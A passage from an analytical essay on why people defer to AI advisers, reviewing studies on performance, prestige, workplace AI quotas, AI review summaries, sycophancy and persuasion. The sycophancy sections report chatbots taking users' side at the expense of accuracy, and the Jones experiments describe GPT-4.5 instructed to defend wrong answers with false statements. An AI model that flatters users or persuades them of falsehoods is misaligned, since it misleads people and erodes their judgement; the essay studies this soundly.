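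These players had learned a skill, as an apprentice does. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well. People have not learned from it how to make these predictions themselves, so they have to keep relying on its answers. Much everyday use of AI is like this. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a contract usually wants an answer and isn't trying to learn how to check contracts.

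### When people think AI is better

When people have no score for an AI, they have to go by how capable they think it is. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose that people also consider whether the task needs personal treatment. Under their Capability–Personalization Framework, people prefer AI to a human when they think the AI is more capable and see no need for the decision to take account of them as individuals. Otherwise, they prefer the human.

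MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films because they want someone to take account of their own case or taste, even though AI does at least as well as people at both tasks.

Qin and colleagues tested the framework on 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They measured preference with Cohen's d, here the average score for AI minus the average score for humans, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred humans elsewhere (d = −0.50). If scores follow a bell curve, the average score for AI was higher than about 61% of the scores for humans in the first case, and the average score for humans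 was higher than about 69% of the scores for AI in the second.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* divides the results into four groups. These are the figures after Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers, with the range that should contain the true effect in 80% of new studies:

| How people see the task | Average preference for AI | Range for 80% of new studies |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, no personal treatment needed | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
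| AI more capable, personal treatment needed | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment needed | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, no personal treatment needed | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The performance account fits the results well on impersonal tasks, where greater perceived AI capability goes with a shift of 0.74, from a clear preference for humans to a modest preference for AI. It fits poorly on personal tasks, because people prefer humans by about the same amount whether or not they think AI is more capable. The ranges are also wide enough that a new study could well find that people prefer the human even on the tasks that suit AI best.

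A defender of the performance account could answer that personal treatment is part of performance. A doctor who notices what is unusual about a patient may treat that patient better, even if a machine is more accurate on average. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Lu instead attributes the preference to people's desire to see themselves as unique. Patients who learn that the machine took every detail of their case into account should become willing to use it if the defender is right, but would still want a human doctor if Lu is right. The meta-analysis can't settle this, because it compares tasks and doesn't vary what patients know.

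It is also unclear why people think AI is capable. In this meta-analysis, a separate group of coders, rather than the participants, rated how capable they thought AI was in each of 93 situations. A coder who rates AI highly at detecting fraud has probably never compared its record with a human's, and may be repeating what others believe. The claim that people follow AI because they think it is capable is therefore compatible with the prestige account, which is partly a theory of how people come to think someone is capable. To support the performance account, a study would have to show that perceived capability follows the AI's actual record more closely than its reputation.

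The studies appeared between 2000 and 2022, so they mostly concern robots and specialised algorithms and predate the wide use of chatbots. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, collected 440 results from 76,142 people, in articles published up to 2023. They found a slight overall preference for humans (d = −0.21), which has weakened over time.

The full output, *Descriptive Statistics*, tests the performance account more directly. People preferred the human by 0.53 where the AI was worse, by 0.23 where the two were equal, and by 0.11, too little to distinguish from zero, where the AI was better. They also preferred human experts to AI by 0.27 but had no preference between AI and human non-experts. Performance clearly matters, in the direction the account predicts. But if it were all that mattered, people would have no preference between equals and would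 prefer the AI when it was better. The evidence on superior AI is fairly thin, because it comes from only 35 of the 440 results.

### Whether prestige explains anything extra

A person could take account of other people's opinions without any special bias toward the prestigious. In *Rethinking Prestige Bias*, the philosopher of science Azita Chellappoo argues that researchers use the term "prestige bias" for several different processes, and that common sense, applied to a goal with limited information, could explain many of the findings equally well.

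Part of the problem is that researchers define prestige differently. Theorists and field researchers usually mean respect for someone's skill and the favours that respect brings. In some laboratory experiments, prestige means only that other people look at a demonstrator, or even at an arrowhead. Chellappoo compares this to defining depression as low serotonin and then testing whether the two are connected. In daily life, people can also admire someone without copying them, or copy only some of what they do. Many people admired Stephen Hawking, but few apart from physicists wanted to copy his ideas. Others copy Kylie Jenner's make-up but not her business practices.

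The same pattern of copying can also come from different mental processes. Some people may attend to a respected person automatically, without noticing. Others may reason that a respected person is probably a good source. According to Chellappoo, distinctive predictions follow only from the automatic process. It should lead people to copy respected people even where respect is a poor guide to skill, and they should be largely unaware of doing so. People who use prestige only where it helps, and can explain why, are simply pursuing their goals.

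Chellappoo discusses pregnant women in Fiji who avoid certain sea creatures that can carry toxins. They learn these taboos from female relatives and respected "wise women", and the researchers who studied them call this prestige-biased learning. Chellappoo compares them with an imagined pregnant woman in Cambridge who gives up brie after consulting her mother, her doctor and the National Health Service's website. Common sense explains what she does, and Chellappoo sees no reason to explain the Fijian women differently. The same explanation would fit a pregnant woman who asks a chatbot what not to eat because it has been right before and her sister recommends it.

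The best reply is that the common-sense account and prestige bias are compatible. *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) describes prestige bias as a shortcut for finding successful people without assessing everyone's success. A sensible person uses such a shortcut only when checking is difficult, so we should expect flexible behaviour. The common-sense account also predicts little until someone specifies what people believe. For example, we can't predict which sources a woman will trust just from knowing that she wants a healthy pregnancy. Prestige theory predicts that other people's deference to a source will influence her most where she can't judge the advice herself.

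This reply keeps the theory's predictions but drops the claim that the bias is automatic. A little evidence supports that claim. Chellappoo describes a survey in which users of the website Reddit ranked social influence low among their reasons for voting posts up or down. Yet in other research, adding artificial upvotes made further upvotes more likely. If people don't notice that the crowd affects them, they can't be weighing its opinion deliberately. But the two findings come from separate studies, and upvotes show a post's popularity rather than respect for its author.

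For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether people choose a popular chatbot by reasoning or through an automatic bias. Chellappoo accepts that a group can come to share the same habits either way. If a million people each sensibly decide to use the most popular chatbot, they will all be exposed to the same mistakes. The difference matters more to anyone trying to change their behaviour. An experimenter could tell people that a chatbot's user numbers came from a random draw. People who had been reasoning from the numbers should then ignore them, while those with an automatic bias should still be influenced to some extent.

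### Approving of AI and following it

If people followed AI purely because it performs well, how readily they followed it would roughly match how competent they thought it was. On the prestige account, they should follow it more the more they respect it. Studies that measure both opinions and behaviour partly conflict with both accounts.

Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI, where it existed, was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of another meta-analysis, reports a similar gap. People rated AI and human advice about equally when they only had to evaluate it, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to act on it. This preference was weaker when the decision had little to do with them personally.

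"Attitudes" covers both what people think of AI and how they feel about it, and these differ. Zehnle and colleagues separated them:

| Type of response | All years | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as judging competence | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| Behavioural | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| Affective, or how people feel about AI | −0.31 | −0.17 |

In the recent studies, people judge AI to be about as competent as humans, but their behaviour still slightly favours humans. If performance alone determined whom people follow, we would not expect this preference. The comparison is loose, however, because the figures in each row often come from different studies, and a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation could partly reflect differences in their tasks.

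In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) found nearly the opposite. People approved less of an AI but were still persuaded by it. Participants read about difficult legal cases, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole, and marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read an argument for one side from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and marked their opinion again.

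In the first study, with 196 people, arguments moved opinion 5 to 9 points toward the advice, and Aydin and Malle found no significant difference between the AI and the human. Yet participants approved less of the AI, by about 10 points in a case about an insanity plea and about 8 in the parole case, though the parole difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

In the second study, 211 people heard from both advisers, who argued for opposite sides. The two were again about equally persuasive, but approval of the AI was 11.5 points lower in the parole case and 23.3 points lower in the insanity case. Landes, Francis and Everett found the same pattern with moral advice.

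The participants objected mainly to the AI's moral qualities rather than its competence. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated their trust in its ability and reliability at 3.14, against 3.47 for the human. For moral qualities such as sincerity and benevolence, the ratings were 2.54 for the AI and 3.48 for the human. Once Aydin and Malle accounted for moral trust, the gap in approval disappeared.

If prestige depends only on skill and knowledge, the AI had nearly as much of it as the human did, but it lacked the goodwill that usually comes with prestige among people. The students in the University of British Columbia study, for example, tended to like the group members they respected. People who defer to AI may therefore respect its skill without feeling the affection that a skilled person often attracts.

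Neither trust nor approval predicted how far anyone's opinion moved, which is a more serious difficulty for the prestige account. The correlations between these ratings and opinion change were between −.10 and .03, and they were as weak for the human adviser as for the AI, so respect didn't seem to affect persuasion in either case.

The most likely reason is that the arguments persuaded people. Aydin and Malle chose closely balanced cases and wrote a reasonable argument for each side, and a good argument can change someone's mind whoever makes it. If so, the participants were not deferring, and the study provides little evidence about why people defer. The participants also had nothing at stake, since they were giving opinions on somebody else's case.

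The arguments could also explain why this study and the meta-analyses seem to disagree. People may hesitate to choose an AI as their adviser, or to follow its advice, but still consider its reasons fairly once they have read them. This is only a guess, because no study here measured all of these responses in the same people.

Experimenters could test this by giving participants an adviser's verdict without reasons, and varying the adviser's track record separately from how much participants respect it. If participants followed the more accurate adviser however little they respected it, performance would explain their deference. Performance could not be the whole explanation if they followed a more respected adviser with a worse record.

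## The case that deference to AI is imposed or induced

Both the prestige and performance accounts assume that people choose to follow AI. But an employer can order its staff to use an AI system, a website can show an AI summary above everything else, and colleagues can stop answering questions and send people to a chatbot. A chatbot can also win people's trust by telling them what they want to hear. In all these cases, people could follow an AI that they don't respect and have never found to be accurate.

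### How many people have to use AI

Some employers now require employees to use AI. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on workplaces where employees must log a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure use.

Few workers are required to use AI. In a survey with CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 6% of workers were at companies that required AI use and 5% were at companies that banned it, while 34% could choose and 55% had no official policy. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026) also puts the share with a requirement at 6%. In the SurveyMonkey survey, 63% of workers used AI at work at least occasionally, so workers required to use it can make up at most about a tenth of users.

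Informal pressure is more common. According to SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), 45% of entry-level and early-career professionals feel pressure to use AI in their jobs. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that employees whose managers actively support AI are nearly twice as likely to use it frequently. But managers may support AI mainly in jobs where it is useful, so their support may not be the cause. If their support does increase use, the reason is also unclear. Staff may worry about ignoring someone who decides their pay, or they may respect their manager's judgement and take her enthusiasm as a sign that the tool is good.

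### A quota of 200 queries a month

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. The rule led significantly more people to try the assistant for the first time. But employees' monthly totals bunched at 200, and 31% of the queries repeated earlier ones or had nothing to do with work.

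The company later revised its incentives and lowered the target to 100. Branches made the change at different times, which allowed Gong and colleagues to estimate its effect. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. The drop in other queries was too small to distinguish from zero. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%.

Most of the extra activity under the higher target was therefore compliance. An employee who repeats the same question to reach a quota is obeying the company rather than deferring to the assistant's judgement. The real queries are harder to interpret. They barely fell when the company halved the target, which suggests that employees had their own reasons for sending them. But 100 queries a month is still a quota, so the study can't show how much employees would use the assistant without one. It also counted questions without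 measuring whether employees followed the answers.

A company that relies on what employees tell their bosses about AI could also easily mistake obedience for respect. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees lie about how much AI has helped them and feel pressure to use it even when it slows them down.

### Who is making the threat

Zeng and colleagues point out that institutions can give managers legitimate control over rewards and punishments, which creates the conditions for dominance. By that standard, an employer who enforces a quota for AI use has some dominance over its staff, but the AI assistant has none because it threatens nobody. Employees who send it queries to meet the quota are deferring to the employer.

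Employers can also reverse an instruction to use AI. Huxiu's *特斯拉设AI支出上限，企业开始收紧员工AI使用成本* (2026), a Chinese business report, describes how Amazon used an internal leaderboard to encourage staff to use AI and then closed it. Tesla capped each employee's spending on AI tools at $200 a week from July 2026. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reports that incentives to use AI are changing as costs rise. Employees who use AI more or less because they are told to are deferring to the company.

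An AI system would come closer to dominance if it decided matters that people depend on, such as who gets which shifts or whose benefits stop. A claimant might then do whatever the software seemed to require, for fear of losing money. But the benefits agency would still be the one stopping the payments, and it could overrule the software or switch it off. Some users call an AI their master, but the word alone does not show that they fear it.

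In the models that Zeng and colleagues review, dominant individuals can impose less on people who can go elsewhere. An engineer with another job offer, for example, can more safely ignore a quota for AI use. Subordinates also have leverage when they provide something that can't be forced from them. An employer that requires 200 queries a month can't force employees to take the answers seriously.

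### How people treat dominant neighbours

The best evidence on how people resist dominance outside the laboratory comes from Redhead and colleagues' study of four rural Colombian communities. The researchers showed 496 people photographs of their neighbours and asked them to mark those they found especially dominant, worthy of respect, frightening or trustworthy, among other things. Participants then played three games in private for real money. They could give coins to their neighbours, take coins that the researchers had placed on the neighbours' photographs, or pay 1,000 pesos to cut a neighbour's earnings by 4,000. The stakes averaged about $45 per person, or two days' pay at the minimum wage.

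In all four communities, people were more likely to fear, distrust and pay to punish neighbours they saw as dominant. In three of the four, they were also more likely to take money from them. Overall, people with a reputation for dominance earned less from others' decisions, while those with a reputation for prestige earned more. However, people paid to punish in fewer than 1% of the possible pairs of neighbours.

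In every community but the smallest, people were somewhat more likely to befriend, trust and give money to a neighbour they saw as dominant, though the link was much weaker than for prestige. Redhead and colleagues suggest that dominant people often have authority in local matters, which makes them useful friends. In the same three communities, dominant people also gave a little more to the neighbours who saw them as dominant, perhaps to keep allies. All of these results are correlations, so they cannot show whether people punish a neighbour for being dominant or for something else dominant people tend to do.

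Redhead and colleagues add that pushing back may be risky, slow or impossible when a dominant person has institutional power. Employers have that kind of power, so workers are unlikely to revolt openly against compulsory AI. But the Colombian participants made their choices in private, where a dominant neighbour could not take revenge. If people treat compulsory AI as an extension of a dominant institution, we would expect them to resist it in private too.

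If employers impose deference to AI, staff should meet their usage quotas but ignore the AI's answers when nobody checks, whereas people who follow an AI because they respect it should follow it just as much in private. Staff should also use the AI much less once the requirement ends, and those who could easily find another job should comply least. Staff should also come to dislike the AI or the employer.

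The padded queries at the medical-device company fit the prediction of hidden resistance. A survey by Omni Calculator (2026) fits it less well. In that survey, 26% of 918 employed adults said they had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team, but they rarely did so out of fear. Their most common reason was pride in their own work. The leaders who pushed AI hardest were also among the most likely to avoid it in secret, whereas resistance to dominance should come mostly from the people under them. Many respondents had no order to resist, because the survey included people whose employers did not require AI.

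Compulsion could also turn into another kind of deference. Someone who tries an AI only to meet a quota may find that it gives good answers and keep using it for that reason, as the performance account would predict. The quota could also create a misleading sign of prestige. A new employee who sees all her colleagues consult the assistant every day may conclude that they respect it, when they are only meeting the quota.

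An experiment could distinguish these possibilities. A company could require a randomly chosen half of its staff to consult an AI before certain decisions, show everyone the same advice, and let managers see only some of the decisions. If the staff required to consult the AI followed its advice more than the others did only when a manager could see, they would be submitting to the manager. If they also followed it more in private, something other than the threat would have to explain the difference.

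### When the AI's answer comes first

An AI can also influence people because its answer is the first or only one they see. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this with 278 people who imagined buying four products for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, and twice more as they saw an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of four real reviews. They were assigned at random to see either the summary or the reviews first. The researchers edited each summary to be clearly positive or clearly negative, and chose the reviews in the same way.

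They calculated the influence of each source as

influence = (rating after − rating before) × direction

where the direction is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one. A participant who rated the camera 4 out of 5, read a negative summary and lowered the rating to 2 would have an influence score of (2 − 4) × (−1) = 2.

The AI summary moved participants' opinion of a product by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews, but only about 0.4 when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two sources conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews.

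Participants also underestimated the summary's effect on them. They ranked it more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, yet it influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28%. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." This fits poorly with the prestige account, because people were following a source they said they valued less.

The effect of order may be partly sensible, however, because someone who has already read four reviews has less to learn from a summary. The summaries began with "Customers say", so participants may have thought of them as the views of other buyers rather than of an AI. Participants also were not spending real money.

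On many real websites the AI summary comes first, and people may never reach the reviews that could correct it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links below it. A designer can therefore increase an AI's influence by moving its summary up the page, without making the AI more accurate or respected.

Human advice can also become harder to get. In the SurveyMonkey survey, 23% of workers who use AI, and 34% of those who use it daily, had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them. Half of those who gave reasons wanted colleagues to be more self-sufficient, and 44% wanted to save time and avoid interruptions. Busy experts can now send learners to a chatbot instead of making them compete for their time.

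If a respected engineer says "ask the AI first", a junior colleague loses a human adviser but may also take the referral as an endorsement of the AI, which is a prestige cue. If so, a referral made because the AI gives good answers, a reason that 34% chose, should increase the colleague's reliance on the AI more than one made because the engineer is busy. If both had the same effect, the lack of a human adviser would be the better explanation.

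So far there is little sign that human advice is disappearing from most workplaces. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said that AI now handled at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. But handing over a task is different from asking for advice, and the 20% includes people who handed over only one task. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that most frequent users have noticed no change in how much they collaborate. In the SurveyMonkey survey, only 6% of AI users go to AI first when they meet a problem, while 58% try to work it out themselves before they ask.

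### Chatbots that take the user's side

An AI can also gain trust through sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

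The researchers then ran two experiments to test how such support affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read an AI's reply, which said they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but Cheng and colleagues instructed one to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

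These are the average differences between people who got the flattering AI and people who got the critical one:

| What participants reported | Imagined quarrel | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
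| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The published version, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), adds an experiment with 801 people. All of them read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written them. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the advice as better. Yet flattering replies changed their view of the quarrel about as much under either label, so knowing that the adviser was an AI and trusting it less did not protect them. Flattery again raised people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to return to it.

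The gap in trust may come as much from a dislike of criticism as from a liking for praise, because the other group was told they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The evidence of "dependence" is also weak, since people only estimated, after one session, how likely they were to use the AI again, and nobody checked whether they did.

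These participants also may not have deferred to the AI, since a flattering chatbot mostly gives people their own answer back. Some may have been unsure at first and accepted the chatbot's verdict, but the experiments can't show this because they compared the groups only after the advice. They do show that flattery increases trust, but no one has tested whether that trust leads people to follow the AI on something else. An experimenter could test this by having a chatbot flatter some people about a quarrel and criticize others, then give both groups a wrong answer to a factual question. If the flattered people accepted it more often, flattery would have produced deference.

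### Flattery in the opposite direction

In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, apprentices flatter the hunter, but a sycophantic chatbot flatters the learner.

Flattery may go to whoever has the time that others are competing for. A hunter can teach only a few people, so apprentices compete for his time and flatter him. A chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, but those people have limited time, so the companies behind the chatbots compete for it, and the chatbots flatter their users.

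Companies can induce deference to AI without planning to. Developers train models partly to satisfy users in the moment, and people rate flattering replies more highly. Cheng and colleagues think such training has probably already pushed models toward appeasing people. They add that developers have little reason to correct this tendency, because flattery brings users back.

Flattery is also less informative when it goes from the AI to its users instead of from learners to an expert. When several apprentices praise one hunter and ignore another, a newcomer learns something about the two hunters. Praise from a chatbot that praises nearly everyone gives users no information about how well they have behaved, though they may think it does. Participants in the experiments called the AI "objective" and "fair" about as often when it flattered them as when it criticised them.

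A warm and modest chatbot behaves rather like a prestigious person, since Zeng and colleagues report that prestigious people tend to praise others, make light of themselves and invite criticism. But a good teacher's praise depends on the pupil's work, whereas the sycophantic chatbot in the experiments had instructions to approve of whatever the user had done.

### Whether flattered people defer freely

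In one sense, people who defer to AI plainly do so freely. Nobody threatens them, they can close the app at any time, and many say they would like to come back. Their deference is not a response to dominance, because they have nothing to fear.

But prestige rests on skill or knowledge, and flattery is evidence of neither. The flattered participants thought the AI was more capable, although the researchers had changed only whose side it took. They gave their respect freely, but they mistook the AI's support for a sign of ability.

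It matters whether people would withdraw their trust if they understood what the chatbot was doing. Cheng and colleagues suggest that they might, as people do when they learn that a friend's compliments were insincere. The 2026 results offer some support, since flattery changed people's judgement more when they thought the adviser was objective. The experiment on real conflicts could have tested this directly. At the end, the researchers explained that they had decided in advance which side the AI would take, but they did not ask about trust again. A fall to the other group's level would have shown that the participants had been deceived. If trust had stayed high, they might simply have enjoyed the support and chosen it knowingly.

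Flattery could also make later dominance easier. Zeng and colleagues note that dominant people use pleasing tactics as well as coercive ones, and that giving someone benefits can be a way of seeking dominance if it makes a later threat to withhold them more effective. A company could raise the price or change the terms for someone whose main source of comfort was its chatbot, and that person would find it hard to refuse. This would require much stronger dependence than a 13% rise in people's stated willingness to return indicates. It would also require a lack of alternatives, and at present a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor in a few minutes.

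## Whether people can tell a reliable AI adviser from an unreliable one

The three accounts disagree about what makes people trust an AI. On the performance account, people trust an AI because it gets good results. On the prestige account, people who can't see results rely instead on indirect signs, such as a confident tone or a large following. On the third account, people defer because of pressure, page design or flattery, so an AI's accuracy should matter little, even to people who can see it.

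To compare these accounts, an experimenter has to control both how accurate an AI is and whether people learn how accurate it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

### An adviser that is always wrong

Participants first answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was which is smoother, a billiard ball or an exact model of the Earth of the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again.

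In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers gave it an answer to defend and allowed it to make false statements. It defended the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in two of them or in none, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

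The 123 psychology students in the first experiment learned something about how reliable their AI adviser was, but most still followed one that had always been wrong. They were shown the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt very unsure about, 95% switched to the AI's answer if it had been right all four times before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had been wrong all four times.

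In the second experiment, another 128 students had the same kind of conversations but never learned the correct answers. They switched 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, so the AI's record made no difference.

People change their minds easily about questions on which they barely have an opinion, so in the third experiment the researchers gave the AI a harder task. For the fifth conversation with each of 420 students, they picked the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI had to talk the student out of that answer. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answers along the way. About half the students did not chat and only read a one-line message giving the AI's answer.

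These are the shares of students who gave up their correct answer for the AI's wrong one:

| Did students learn the correct answers? | AI's record | After a conversation | After a one-line message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | Always right | 38% | 19% |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 16% |

Only about 3% would have switched by chance. With feedback, a good record more than tripled the AI's influence in conversation. Without feedback, the AI that was always wrong had slightly more influence than the one that was always right, but the ten-point gap could be due to chance.

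The fourth experiment compared AI advice with human advice. Of 386 American adults, 263 answered questions and the rest served as advisers. Everyone who received advice learned the correct answers, and each adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. The researchers did not say whether the adviser was a person or GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI.

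Across all conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations where the participant and adviser agreed from the start. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, before it had any record, 83% of participants switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's.

A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, participants followed the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

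But the human advisers were at a disadvantage. They were ordinary participants, and the researchers told them which answer to defend whether or not they believed it. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". A listener may reasonably attribute such an adviser's correct answers to luck. The experiment doesn't show that people would follow an AI more than a physicist, because it compares an articulate AI with a stranger who may know nothing about the subject.

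### Trust that comes before any record

The performance account correctly predicts that people who can see the results will follow an accurate AI more than an inaccurate one. Students did this even when the AI's messages were one line long, which gave them no chance to build a rapport with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that the students may simply have learned how well the AI's answer predicted the right one, as people learn whether a weather forecast is reliable.

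The account explains participants' initial trust less well. Most people followed the AI in the first conversation, and their trust fell only when they saw it make mistakes. If trust came only from an adviser's results, people would trust a new adviser little at first and more as it proved reliable. Some evidence suggests that trust could also rise. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be right, a perfect record raised its success from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this comparison in advance, and a stricter version was inconclusive.

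People may have trusted the AI at first because they had used chatbots before and found them accurate, which would fit the performance account, or because they knew that hundreds of millions of people use them, which would fit the prestige account. Or the AI's first few messages may have impressed them. The researchers called both the AI and the humans "advisors", but the humans persuaded far fewer people, so any endorsement implied by the title probably doesn't explain this trust by itself.

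Strong initial trust could also explain why people kept following an AI that was always wrong. Suppose someone treats their past experience as a number of answers they have already seen, and adds the new answers to it:

expected accuracy = (right answers before + right answers now) / (all answers before + all answers now)

After four mistakes, someone who started with almost no expectations, equivalent to one right answer out of two, would expect the AI to be right 17% of the time (1/6). Someone whose experience of chatbots was equivalent to eight right answers out of ten would still expect it to be right 57% of the time (8/14), and could sensibly prefer its answer to a guess.

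This defence does not fit what the students in the first experiment reported. They rated the AI that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and 5.6 out of 7 for how often it said incorrect things. With only two possible answers, anyone who thinks an adviser is usually wrong should choose the answer it didn't give. Yet 61% chose the AI's answer, so the students' willingness to follow the AI had fallen less than their opinion of it.

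The students were also unsure why the AI had been wrong. They rated "made errors" and "intentionally instructed to argue for an incorrect answer" as about equally likely, although only the second was true. Someone who attributes bad advice to honest mistakes may keep listening to an adviser they would otherwise avoid.

The results give the third account only limited support. Nobody threatened the participants, and the large effect of feedback shows that they cared about accuracy. Flattery did seem to help. After accounting for how participants opened the conversation, Jones and colleagues found that the odds of a participant switching were about 2.5 times as high when the AI flattered them in its first message. This is a correlation. Flattery also can't be essential, because GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered participants in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for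 GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

The experiments also provide limited evidence about the prediction that novices rely on AI more than experts do. People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, while people who enjoy thinking hard were slightly harder. But only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so there were few real experts to compare.

Jones and colleagues did not tie participants' pay to accuracy, and people might be more careful when mistakes cost them money. But The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a study in which paying for accuracy raised the scores of people with AI advice only from 9% to 16%, while people without AI scored 27%. The lack of such payment is therefore unlikely to explain all of the trust that Jones and colleagues found. Their experiments also lasted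 only one session, and someone who uses the same chatbot for a year has many more chances to catch its mistakes.

### Judging the answer instead of the adviser

Students could spot some of the bad answers without help. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time if the AI was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. But by the fifth conversation they followed the two AIs equally, so rejecting many of the false answers had not made them more suspicious of the AI that gave them.

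Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to decide that the AI was unreliable. They held a mistake against the AI only after an outside source confirmed it.

How well people resisted false answers also depended on how sure they were initially. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it defended the truth than when it defended a false answer to people who were 90% sure of their own answer, but only about one point more persuasive to people who were 50% sure. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they are likely to be in the group that can't tell true answers from false ones. High confidence doesn't protect people much either, because 45% of the answers that participants gave to these tricky questions with at least 90% confidence were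 wrong.

Landes and colleagues found a similar pattern with moral advice. In their second study, 490 people in Britain judged an everyday dilemma, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 when a stranger would pay $300. They then tried "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with secret instructions to be either useful or useless. The useless version told one participant with lazy teammates to hold "daily interpretive dance sessions" and keep at least three varieties of potted plants at work.

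Participants then returned to the dilemma and read a sensible paragraph of advice, supposedly from the same AI, that recommended either the selfish or the generous choice. They moved toward whichever choice it recommended, and the AI's earlier performance made no significant difference to how far they moved. They had noticed that performance, though, rating the quality of the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50.

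On both the performance and prestige accounts, people should have discounted advice from an AI that had just recommended interpretive dance. The sensible paragraph may have repaired the AI's reputation, since the useless version's rating rose from −33 to about 1 after participants read it. They may have decided that the AI was unpredictable and that this was one of its good answers.

The third study tested whether the reasons in the advice had persuaded people. All 663 participants used the useful version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish choice. One group read good reasons for it. A second group read only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma, which kept the text the same length. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops "are known to become sentient" and might resent a low price.

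Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points toward the recommendation on the 100-point scale, while advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough, then defer to it unless something looks wrong.

This is some of the best evidence that people defer to AI in the strict sense, because a recommendation alone changed their judgement. It isn't conclusive, though, because the neutral summary reminded readers that they could earn another $100, and some may have thought of the selfish reasons themselves. The study also had no group that answered twice without advice, so a little of the change could have happened anyway. Unlike the students who got feedback, participants could never learn that the AI had been wrong, because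 moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers.

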